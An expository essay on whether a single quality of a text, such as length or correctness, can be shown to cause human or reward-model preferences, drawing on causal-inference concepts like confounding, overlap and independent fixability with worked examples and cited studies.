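# Can One Quality of a Text Be Shown to Cause a Preference? Entangled Attributes in Ratings and Reward Models

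## What it means to say that one attribute causes a preference

Language model developers rely heavily on raters' choices between answers, both to train new models and to rank existing ones. A rater reads a question and two responses, then picks the better one. Many researchers study what drives these choices. They mostly work with attributes, which are qualities a text can have more or less of, such as correctness, helpfulness, confidence or length. People who repeat the findings tend to reduce them to a claim about a single attribute, for example "raters prefer longer answers".

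The sentence has at least three readings:

- Longer answers win more often than shorter ones.
- Making an answer longer would make it more likely to win.
- Raters value length itself, so that of two answers alike in every other way the longer would win.

Anyone with the records can count wins to check whether longer answers win more often. The claim that making an answer longer would help it win is a prediction about everything the added words bring, including useful content. The claim that length itself causes the preference leaves that content out. It is a single-attribute claim, which says that changing one attribute while holding everything else fixed would change a preference or a score. An accusation of "length bias" is correct only if the single-attribute claim is true, since few people would object to raters who pick longer answers for their extra facts.

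Comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected texts gives different results in different datasets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and had four models compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined human choices in which the chosen and rejected answers were almost equal in length, averaging 956 and 940 characters respectively.

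Finding out how length affects preference requires changing the length of a text. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told a GPT-4 model to answer 805 instructions either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and another GPT-4 model compared the results with the first model's ordinary answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. Changing the instruction had a large effect, but asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. Direct edits have the same problem. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), the lengthened version of a short sentence on the benefits of exercise also mentions jogging and cycling, specifies thirty minutes a day and brings in cortisol. A reader who prefers the longer version may like the added information.

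Shortening texts also changes more than their length. When Zarei and colleagues forced every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. A shared limit removes the difference in length, but it also evens out how much each summary can contain.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to isolating length by using grade-school maths problems, whose solutions a writer can shorten or lengthen while the answer stays correct. Its standard is only that length should not affect the score when correctness is held fixed. Clarity may still change as a solution gets longer, so the comparison fixes correctness but not necessarily everything else.

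### From choices to scores

The records themselves go by the name of preference data: which of two or more responses a rater preferred, or what scores the rater gave. To get from choices to scores, researchers usually use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden score *s* and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. An answer that wins 70% of the time is about 0.85 points ahead.

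A reward model, typically a language model, learns from preference data to give any response such a score. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and developers then use it in place of human raters to train or evaluate other models. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that is prompted to rate or compare texts without this training, as in the GPT-4 comparisons above. Single-attribute claims can concern human raters, reward models or model judges, and a claim that holds for one need not hold for another.

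Only differences between scores matter in the formula. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given question leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices can fix the scores only up to such a shift, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A bigger problem is that the score is a single number, with no separate entry for each attribute. If the long answers in the training data are nearly always the complete ones, a reward model that in effect counts words will predict nearly the same choices as one that in effect checks for completeness. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues note that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable in preference data from one that matters. The difference becomes important when developers use the reward model to train another model. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that training on human feedback relied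 "to a surprising extent" on making responses longer.

### What would have happened to the same answer

Suppose a 400-word explanation of how vaccines work wins its comparison. Would a 150-word version of the same explanation also have won? Statisticians call the results for the long and short versions potential outcomes, and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The effect of length on this one answer is Y(1) − Y(0), but the records contain only the result for the version that the rater saw. This missing result is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*).

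A reward model can score any text in a moment, so a researcher could easily score two versions of a text. But the researcher lacks a second version that differs from the first only in length.

Since single answers vary a great deal, researchers usually ask about the average treatment effect, which is the mean of these differences:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

If lengthening a hundred answers turned twelve losses into wins and four wins into losses, the average treatment effect would be eight percentage points. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to reward models, with the score as the outcome. They contrast it with a simpler calculation, the average score of texts that have the attribute minus the average score of texts that lack it. If the negative texts in a collection also happen to contain more typos, the simpler calculation can show a large "effect" of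 sentiment on a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment.

The change also has to be reasonably specific. A writer can lengthen an answer by adding an example, adding a caveat or repeating the conclusion. Feder and colleagues list this requirement among the basic assumptions and call it consistency. If different versions of a treatment lead to different outcomes and nobody records which version occurred, the potential outcome has no single value. If added examples win comparisons and repetition loses them, "the effect of length" is an average over whatever mix of the two is in the data.

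The typos illustrate a wider problem called confounding. A confounder affects both the attribute under study and the outcome, so it can make the attribute appear to cause the outcome when it doesn't. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum where posts under a female icon get fewer likes. If users with that icon write more often about topics that the wider audience likes less, topic is a confounder, and the icon itself may have no effect on likes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a similar problem in preference data. Medical experts ask about niche topics, which draws answers full of jargon, and experts also tend to like such answers. If the data come from a service where users write their own questions, jargon would then look popular in general, when it is popular with the experts whose questions prompted it.

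A mediator is something through which an attribute has its effect. If a request for a longer answer leads the writer to cover more steps, and covering more steps wins comparisons, then completeness mediates the effect of the request. Holding completeness fixed removes that part of the effect from the estimate. This is appropriate for a claim about length itself, but a developer deciding whether to ask a model for longer answers needs that part included. Length can also be a mediator. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a path by which the choice of model affects the verdict, and ask how each model would fare without that path.

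Whether completeness is a confounder or a mediator of length's effect on preference depends on how the text was written. If a writer decides to be thorough and needs 500 words to do it, completeness is a confounder, because it influences the length. It is a mediator if the writer has to fill 500 words and finds more to say as a result. Both writers could produce the same page, so readers can't tell from the page alone which process produced it.

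Overlap, often called positivity, is the condition that every combination of attributes has some chance of occurring in the data. Feder and colleagues write this as 0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1, which means that the attribute T is neither certain nor impossible at any value x of the confounders. Separating length from completeness requires some complete answers that are short and some incomplete answers that are long. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use nearly this pair as their example of poor overlap, because complete responses often require elaboration and are therefore rarely succinct.

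### A thousand answers

An invented dataset shows how much depends on the rare combinations of length and completeness. Each of 1,000 answers is compared once with an answer from a common pool. Complete answers win 70% of the time and incomplete ones 30%, regardless of length.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 450 answers, 315 wins (70%) | 50 answers, 35 wins (70%) |
| Incomplete | 50 answers, 15 wins (30%) | 450 answers, 135 wins (30%) |

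If we compare the answers only by length, 315 + 15 = 330 of the 500 long answers win, or 66%, and 35 + 135 = 170 of the 500 short ones win, or 34%. The gap is 32 points even though length has no effect.

The truth comes out when one compares like with like. Among complete answers, long and short both win 70% of the time. Among incomplete answers both win 30%. The difference is zero in each row, so the estimated effect of length at fixed completeness is zero. (This assumes that nothing else that matters differs between the long and short answers within a row. The invented data guarantee it; real data do not.)

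Asking for longer answers can still raise their win rate when raters place no value on length itself. Suppose a developer tells a model to expand its short, incomplete answers, and 80% of them become complete in the process. Their win rate rises from 30% to 62% because raters prefer complete answers.

The estimate depends on the hundred answers in the two rare cells. If each result is an independent draw, chance alone gives the estimate of zero a 95% margin of roughly 9.5 points either way. With 250 answers in each of the four cells, the margin would be under 6 points. With only five answers in each rare cell and 495 in each common one, it would be about 29 points, which is larger than almost any effect anyone has proposed.

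Now empty the rare cells. There are 500 long, complete answers that win 70% of the time and 500 short, incomplete ones that win 30%. Very different raters could have produced these records:

| What the raters respond to | Complete but short answers would win | Incomplete but long answers would win |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness only | 70% | 30% |
| Length only | 30% | 70% |
| Both equally | 50% | 50% |

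Each row fits the observed results perfectly because the rows differ only in their values for answers that do not exist. A million more answers of the same two kinds would make the 70% and the 30% more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows. A statistical model can still produce an estimate, but the estimate has to rely on an assumption about the missing cells. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues corrected for length. The correction includes no check for overlap, so its estimates may be wrong where the needed combinations are missing. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers in such cases.

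*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to compare responses to 30 legal tasks. A language model wrote the responses at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less deep, precise and complete. The better response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether they were responding to good legal analysis or to length.

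The researchers therefore created the missing case, in which the best response was the shorter one. They kept the best responses and regenerated the weaker ones to be about as much longer as they had previously been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these reversed pairs. The best response won 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% of the original versions of the same pairs. If being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter hurts, and nothing else changed, half of that drop (13.3 points) is the contribution of length. The best responses were originally 20.3 points above chance, so length would account for about two thirds of their advantage.

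That is good evidence that lengthening a weaker response makes it win more often. Yang and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the lawyers valued length itself, since a longer response may contain more useful analysis, and regeneration may have changed its quality in other ways. The original comparisons also fit poorly with a simple preference for length, because the lawyers chose the better (and nearly always longer) response 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and only 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

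### Hard to separate and impossible to separate

Two attributes are entangled when one cannot, or in practice does not, vary without the other. The entanglement can lie in the text, as with the lawyers' responses, where length and quality went together because the same instructions produced both, though a good legal memo need not be long. Preference datasets contain many measurable correlations of this kind. The French government's public arena for comparing chatbots is another likely case. Its report, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win even when the quality of information is similar, and that this effect is difficult to separate from what users really prefer.

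Attributes can also be entangled through their meanings. Most definitions of helpfulness include correctness, so nobody can change the dose of a medicine in an answer from right to wrong without also making the answer less helpful.

Attributes can also become entangled in the rater's judgment. Two answers might differ only in how confident they sound, and a rater asked to score their accuracy might still give the confident one a higher mark. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one impression influences other ratings. The attributes are separable in the texts, but the accuracy scores partly reflect confidence. To correct this, a researcher needs a measure of accuracy that does not come from the same impression, since adding texts with unusual combinations of attributes will not fix the scores.

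Epidemiologists distinguish between two kinds of missing combinations. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate deterministic from stochastic positivity and relate the two to what data could identify in principle and what a given sample lets one estimate. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* illustrates deterministic failure with hysterectomy. A person born without a uterus cannot have the operation, so its effect on that person is undefined. In a stochastic failure, the combination is possible but happens to be rare or absent.

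A reward model can become much less accurate on combinations of attributes that are merely rare in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers whose truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, from 0 to 0.9, without ruling out any combination. As the correlation rose, accuracy on new answers with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on answers where the two attributes conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. They call this a statistical difficulty because, in principle, unlimited data of the same kind would overcome it.

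An empty cell in a table of attribute combinations can mean either that the dataset happens to lack that combination or that the combination is impossible. A researcher can test which by trying to write a text that belongs in the cell. A short but complete explanation of how vaccines work takes some skill to write, but a researcher can commission one. No writer can produce advice that gives the wrong dose and is as helpful as advice that gives the right one, and no larger dataset will contain it.

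## Attributes that cannot be changed alone by definition

The wrong-dose example is easy to recognise, but finding other pairs of attributes that no writer can separate requires a stricter account of what it means to change one thing alone. Philosophers of causation have developed one, usually called interventionism.

On this account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, adds that the change has to be regular, so that within some range of circumstances, setting X to a given value leads to the same value of Y or the same probabilities for Y. X and Y also have to be variables, which can each take more than one value. Strictly speaking, then, an answer's length or correctness might cause a preference, but the answer itself cannot, because it is not a variable.

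Many ways of changing X don't count as interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions:

- The intervention alone sets X, overriding whatever usually determines it.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those through which X itself acts.

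A placebo effect breaks the rule that an intervention must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses X. Patients given a useless drug may recover because they expect to, so giving them the drug can change recovery even though the drug itself does nothing. An editor who corrects an answer's spelling while lengthening it breaks the same rule.

The intervention doesn't have to be possible in practice. Any real process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to work out what would happen if only the moon's distance changed, and that is enough for the claim that the moon causes the tides. The encyclopedia contrasts this with changing a raven into a kitten, a change we seem to have no coherent idea of. Claims about a single attribute can fail similarly when the change they describe makes no sense.

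### Setting two attributes separately

A single-attribute claim involves more than an intervention on one attribute, because it also holds the others fixed. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, calls the result of such a change a direct effect. For length, at some level of completeness *c*, it is

E[Y(long, c)] − E[Y(short, c)].

This has a value only if there could be both a long text and a short text with completeness *c*.

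Woodward calls the general requirement independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if every combination of the values they can each take individually is possible, with each variable set by a separate intervention. "Possible" here is mainly a matter of logic, mathematics and meaning, so combinations that causes happen to prevent still count. Woodward proposed the condition to decide whether two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect, but anyone who changes one attribute while holding another fixed needs those attributes to meet it too.

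In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, saying "hello" loudly cannot cause saying "hello", because nobody can do the first without the second. The claim that helpfulness causes preference can have the same problem. If the guidelines tell raters to pick the more helpful answer, and a researcher then measures helpfulness by what they picked, the supposed cause and effect are the same variable. A separate measure of helpfulness, such as whether users finished their task, would make them distinct.

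Two attributes can be closely connected in meaning and still be changed separately. People can want beer and abstain, or drink it out of politeness, so every combination of desire and drinking is possible, even though philosophers once argued that the desire could not cause the drinking because the two were logically connected. Things can also be changed separately when one is part of the other. Ion channels are part of a nerve cell's membrane, yet experimenters can fix the voltage across the whole membrane with a device called a voltage clamp and alter the channels separately. Similarly, a writer can choose the tone of an answer's opening sentence independently of the answer's total word count.

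Correctness and helpfulness fail the test. If *h* is the helpfulness of an answer with the right dose, the direct effect of correctness would be E[Y(right dose, h)] − E[Y(wrong dose, h)]. No text fits the second term, because an answer with the wrong dose cannot have helpfulness *h*.

A more careful editor could not solve the problem with the dose. Care might help with what methodologists call "fat-hand" interventions, which Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, describe as correlated interventions on two variables. For example, an editor who can't lengthen an answer without also making it more formal is making a fat-hand intervention, and a more careful editor might be able to change the length alone.

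The opposite mistake is to require that a change in helpfulness leave correctness, relevance, clarity and its other ingredients unchanged. Helpfulness cannot change if all its ingredients are held fixed, so a finding that it has no effect would follow from the definition, whatever raters prefer. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects this requirement in general, arguing that an intervention on a higher-level variable properly changes the lower-level facts that make it up and that those facts are not confounders.

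### Total cholesterol

If changing the ingredients is the only way to change helpfulness, it matters which ingredient one changes. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with a simplified medical example. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. They give each kind two levels and invent the risks:

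| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In the invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, giving an overall risk of about 48%. If doctors set everyone's total cholesterol to medium, the risk could fall to 10% or rise to 80%. This is because "set total cholesterol to medium" can mean two different manipulations and doesn't specify which.

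Observing people who already have medium cholesterol does not help. Their risk is about 61% simply because nearly three quarters of them reached that level through high LDL.

A randomised trial would not help either. Suppose researchers take people with low levels of both kinds of cholesterol and give a random half of them a drug that raises HDL. Their total rises to medium and their risk falls from 40% to 10%. Another team does the same with a drug that raises LDL, and the risk doubles to 80%. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike, on average, before anyone takes the drug, but it doesn't control how the drug changes each kind of cholesterol. Both teams ran flawless trials and each correctly measured the effect of its own drug, but they could mislabel that effect as the effect of total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines call such an answer misleading, because nothing in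 the trial would indicate that the result depended on how the team changed the total. They consider it more honest to report the range from 10% to 80%, or to answer "can't tell".

The usual remedy for a confounder is to hold it fixed, but holding one component of a total fixed changes which effect we measure. Dong points out that raising total cholesterol while holding HDL fixed is the same as raising LDL.

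A total can still have a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of the example in which the risk is 10% at a low total, 30% at a medium total however it comes about, and 80% at a high total. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect. Woodward gives the example of a gas's temperature. Many arrangements of molecules give the same temperature, and which of them occurs makes practically no difference to the gas's pressure. Whether a total has a definite effect also depends on the outcome. In Spirtes and Scheines's second version, total cholesterol would still have no definite effect on a different disease that only HDL causes.

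Word count, like total cholesterol, is a total whose parts can have different effects, and this matters when the outcome is preference. If each ten words of useful content raised an answer's chance of winning by one percentage point and each ten words of filler lowered it by half a point, then adding a hundred useful words would raise the chance by ten points, adding a hundred words of filler would lower it by five, and adding an even mixture would raise it by two and a half. Three teams could each add exactly a hundred words in a carefully randomised experiment and report three different "effects of length", one of them negative. But length has a fairly definite effect on the time a model needs to write the answer, because that time depends almost entirely on the total number of words.

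### Does water kill?

*Does water kill?*, a 2016 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, makes the general argument. People die from lack of drinking water, from inhaling water, and from drinking far too much at once, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the amount, the route, the period and the alternative. If the intervention is vague, its effect is vague too, and more data will not fix that. Hernán argues that investigators need to add detail only until, as far as experts can tell, the remaining differences would not affect the outcome.

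He and Sarah Taubman had earlier applied this reasoning to obesity. A survey records that someone has a body mass index of 20 but not how they reached it, which matters because exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, that the outcome under a body mass index of 20 is "too vague a concept".

In that paper, Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce argue that this view gives up too much. If states such as obesity and high blood pressure no longer count as causes, epidemiologists can study only interventions and can no longer say that obesity accounts for 100,000 deaths a year. In a reply to critics, Broadbent and colleagues also object that nobody has made clear what makes an intervention well defined. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues instead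 that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate them, and that manipulation is only a convenient way of investigating them.

Dong distinguishes two sources of inconsistent results, which resolves much of this disagreement, at least for texts. The first is an imperfect intervention. Exercise can lower mortality by strengthening the heart as well as by reducing weight. If exercise and liposuction give different results for that reason, exercise is an imperfect intervention on weight, and weight may still have a definite effect that researchers can recover by other means. The second source is the attribute itself, as with total cholesterol, where even perfect interventions give different results.

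Disagreements between editors divide in the same way. Suppose one editor's longer versions win and another's lose. Perhaps the winning editor also corrected spelling, and an edit that left spelling alone would settle the disagreement. Or perhaps both editors only added words, but different ones. Pearl's point that causes don't depend on our ability to manipulate them helps little in this second case, because both editors did manipulate length, and length had no single effect.

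### What readers infer from a change

An edit that changes only one stated attribute can still change what readers believe about others. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey analysed this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). In one of their examples, respondents read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. A random half read that the country is a democracy and the others read that it isn't, but the descriptions are otherwise identical. People who read "democracy" may also assume that the country is richer or allied with their own, and those beliefs could be what reduces their support for an attack.

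Information equivalence means that changing the described trait does not change readers' beliefs about other relevant traits. Without it, the experiment still measures how the word "democracy" affects support, but not how democracy affects support when wealth and alliances are held fixed. Randomisation again does not prevent this problem, because respondents form the extra beliefs after receiving their version.

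An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a related ambiguity in the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim could be about changing an applicant's sex, the employer's belief about the applicant's sex, or the laws and customs under which employers hire. Each is a different experiment, and they would probably have different results.

Raters often make inferences of this kind. If two answers about a medicine are identical except that one adds the sentence "I checked this against the manufacturer's leaflet," a rater who can't check the dose has a reason to think it is right in that answer, and may choose the answer for its apparent accuracy. A researcher could block this inference by telling raters that a pharmacist has verified both answers, but raters could still infer other things from the sentence, such as that the writer is conscientious.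 Telling them this also changes the question being studied, since raters ordinarily have to judge answers that no pharmacist has verified.

### Which pairs come apart

Attributes can be linked in three ways. A definitional link follows from what the attributes' names mean. With a causal link, changing one attribute tends to change the other, though something else can prevent it. A habitual link exists only because of how people and models usually write. Only definitional links violate independent fixability.

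| Pair | Link | Can a text separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | Definitional, in part | An answer can be correct and useless. It cannot contain a serious error and be as helpful as the corrected version. |
| Confidence and making a claim | Definitional | No. Without a claim there is nothing to be confident about. |
| Confidence and correctness | Habitual, for the most part | Yes: "The capital of Turkey is definitely Istanbul." |
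| Amount of information and word count | Causal, with a limit at the extremes | Usually. A fact can replace a sentence of filler. |
| Correctness and the question | Definitional | The same answer can be right for one question and wrong for another. |

A writer can make a correct answer more helpful by making it clearer, without changing its correctness. It is harder to change correctness while keeping helpfulness fixed. If the error is trivial, such as a wrong date in an aside, a writer might improve the layout until the answer is as helpful as before. But then the layout has changed too, much as one can hold total cholesterol steady by raising HDL while lowering LDL.

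The strength of the link also depends on how helpfulness is defined. One set of rating guidelines may include accuracy in helpfulness, while another has raters score accuracy separately and call an answer "helpful" if it addresses the request and is easy to follow. Correcting a date changes helpfulness under the first set but may not under the second. Dong describes this as a general problem, with race as the main example. When people disagree about what makes up a variable, an intervention on it has no single meaning. A research team can make accuracy and helpfulness separable by adopting the narrower definition, but its findings then concern helpfulness only in that sense, which people who read only the headline may not realise.

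By definition, an answer can express a level of confidence only if it makes a claim. "What dose did your doctor prescribe?" asserts nothing about the dose, so it has no level of confidence about it. Scoring its confidence as zero would group it with answers that state a dose hesitantly. The claim need not be true, and confident errors are easy to write. But some ways of lowering confidence also make an answer less wrong. If the meeting is on Wednesday, "The meeting is on Tuesday" is false, while "The meeting is probably on Tuesday" may have been a fair summary of the evidence.

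Adding a fact to an answer makes it longer unless the writer cuts something else. Most answers have something to cut, so the writer can usually keep the length the same. This is impossible only in extreme cases, such as fitting ten separate instructions into five words.

Correctness depends on the question as well as the text, so an experiment can change which answer is correct without changing the answers. A reward model can score "Ankara" and "Istanbul" as answers to the question of which city is Turkey's capital, then score them again for the question of which city is Turkey's largest. "Ankara" is correct for the first question and "Istanbul" for the second. Since scores are comparable only within a question, the relevant measure is the gap between the two answers on each question. Suppose "Ankara" leads by 2 points on the capital question and trails by 1 point on the other. If correctness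 is worth the same on both questions, and nothing else about the answers' appeal depends on the question, correctness is worth 1.5 points and "Ankara" has a half-point advantage for reasons unrelated to correctness. The 1.5 points include the gain in helpfulness that comes with a correct answer, and no choice of questions would remove that gain.

### Specifying the edit

Researchers could describe the effect of a specific edit instead of making claims about an attribute. For example, they could replace "length causes preference" with "adding two sentences of relevant detail makes an answer more likely to win."

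Describing the edit is an improvement because different people can follow the description and researchers can choose at random which answers to edit. Instructions to a model that rewrites answers can serve the same purpose. A developer also learns what to expect from asking writers for two more sentences of detail.

The description is still not fully specific. Two sentences can run to fifteen words or sixty, and the detail can be true or false, or relevant to the topic but of no interest to the person who asked. Hernán's rule is to keep specifying until the remaining differences don't matter. With texts, a team can check this directly by having several writers follow the same instruction independently and comparing the results. If one writer's additions gain ten points and another's lose five, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the instruction covers more than one intervention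 and should be more specific.

The specified claim no longer supports an accusation of length bias, because the added detail brings information as well as words. It also provides little evidence about answers lengthened by repeating the conclusion. And, as Vandenbroucke and colleagues feared for obesity, nobody could attribute a percentage of all preferences to length without specifying which additions they meant.

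Dong defends coarse variables because they cover more cases and are easier to measure, and suggests keeping them where their effects are reasonably uniform. Biodiversity, for example, may be usable as a cause of stability among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways. Length might likewise be usable as a cause within a narrow class of answers, such as worked solutions to school maths problems that a writer lengthens by spelling out the arithmetic. To support a broader claim, a team would have to lengthen answers in several different ways, such as by adding repetition, pleasantries, background or spelled-out steps. If each changed preferences by about the same amount, the team could fairly speak of the effect of length, at least across those ways of adding it. Such uniform effects seem unlikely for answers in general, because some additions are useful and others are filler.

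Specifying the edit more precisely does not separate the effect of correctness from that of helpfulness. "Replace the wrong dose with the right one" is about as specific as an instruction can be, but the edit's definite effect on preference is still a total effect. A researcher who wants a finer answer has to stop treating helpfulness as a single variable and make claims about parts of it that a writer can change separately, such as whether the dose is right and whether the instructions are easy to follow.

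## How quality attributes move together in text

Separate qualities of a text can be hard to tell apart in preference data when they occur together. Accuracy and clarity are separate, since an answer can explain the wrong drug dose clearly. But researchers collect preference data from whatever answers they have, and a writer or model that gets doses right will often explain them well too.

### Comparing profiles instead of texts

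Text data cannot realistically meet the overlap condition if it is taken literally, because every possible question and pair of answers would need some chance of occurring, and hardly any answer occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar get around this with a latent treatment model. They assume that the hidden score behind a rater's choice depends only on a limited set of the text's features, called latent because nobody observes them directly. Some features belong to the question alone, such as topic or type of task. Others belong to the answer, such as length, or to the answer and question together, such as correctness. Two answers to the same question therefore get the same score if their features match, even if their wording differs.

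On this assumption, a researcher can predict the result of a comparison that nobody has run by averaging past comparisons between answers with the same profiles. Overlap only has to hold for profiles, a condition called latent positivity:

0 < P(question has profile x, answer A has profile a, answer B has profile b) < 1, for all x, a and b.

This requirement is far weaker but still demanding. Suppose an answer has only five features, each present or absent, and there are four types of task. Each answer can then have any of 32 profiles, so a comparison of two answers has 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 possible combinations of profiles and task type. Task type matters because it can change the effect of a feature. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing.

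Many of these combinations will be rare in a dataset. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and professional questions tend to draw formal answers.

In this model, a claim about a single feature naturally concerns pairs in which one answer has the feature, the other lacks it, and the two match on everything else. The feature's effect is the average result over such pairs, though it depends on the mix of other features the analyst averages over. The list of features must also be complete, because an omitted feature can be a confounder.

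### Why the exceptions matter

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of rare combinations of attributes using UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored on several attributes. Truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.63 across the dataset. Their main result, as noted in the discussion of overlap, was that reward models trained on highly correlated attributes do much worse when the attributes conflict.

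The researchers calculated the winner of each pair, instead of having people choose, from a score that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They therefore knew exactly what a perfect reward model should learn. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how closely the difference in truthfulness between two answers tracked their difference in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners, but not the attribute scores. The conflict test used only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

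| Correlation in training | Approximate share of conflicting pairs in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The shares come from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes that the differences between answers are normally distributed, so it is only approximate for real scores.

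Only conflicting pairs give evidence about the weights, because an answer that is better on both attributes wins under any positive weights. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the two attributes equal weight. Under the same normal assumption, it picks the wrong answer in about 15% of all pairs when the attributes are uncorrelated, but in fewer than 4% when they correlate at 0.9. Training then has little error to correct, even though the model is still wrong on about a quarter of the conflicting pairs.

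Correlation in training explains only part of the gap between the two accuracy columns. Even the models trained on uncorrelated attributes did 4.8 points worse on conflicting pairs, probably because an answer's advantage on one attribute partly cancels its disadvantage on the other, leaving the two answers closer overall. The fall within the last column, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is better evidence of correlation's effect. The models were also small networks that worked from a fixed Llama 3 8B model's representation of each text, and a reward model with all its weights trained might lose more or less accuracy.

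In a second experiment, the researchers removed the exceptions altogether. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. An extended version of the dataset adds simulated labels for the opposite combinations. The researchers varied how often the labeller's objective matched the type of prompt, then tested the models on mismatches. With 90% matches in training, a plain reward model scored 55.9% on mismatches, and a model trained to ignore the type of prompt scored 58.9%. With 100% matches, they scored 54.9% and 53.5%. The special training helped only when the training data included some mismatches. This experiment entangled the type of prompt with the labeller's objective, rather than two attributes of an answer, but a combination missing from the data causes the same problem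 in both cases.

### What a correlation costs

Statisticians have a standard measure of how much harder it is to estimate separate effects when attributes are correlated. Suppose a regression estimates how much each of two attributes adds to a score with the other held fixed. If the attributes correlate at *r*, the variance of each estimate is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

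VIF = 1 / (1 − r²),

which is called the variance inflation factor. Only the variation in one attribute that the other does not predict can help to separate them, and that is a fraction 1 − r² of the total.

The factor is about 1.7 at UltraFeedback's correlation of 0.63. At 0.9 it is 5.3, so 15,000 pairs would be worth only about 2,850 uncorrelated ones for this purpose. It rises to 50 at 0.99 and is infinite at 1. This fits Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's description of their result as a statistical difficulty rather than a failure of identification.

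A factor of 1.7 is manageable, but the formula assumes that the researcher has measured both attributes accurately and that their effects are linear. The reward models in the experiment had no such measurements and had to infer the attributes from the text. With more than two attributes, r² becomes the share of one attribute's variation that all the others jointly predict, which can be large even if no two attributes are closely correlated.

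### How closely human ratings move together

Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate much more closely than GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. A second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), contains responses from mostly stronger models, with at least three raters per response.

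| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

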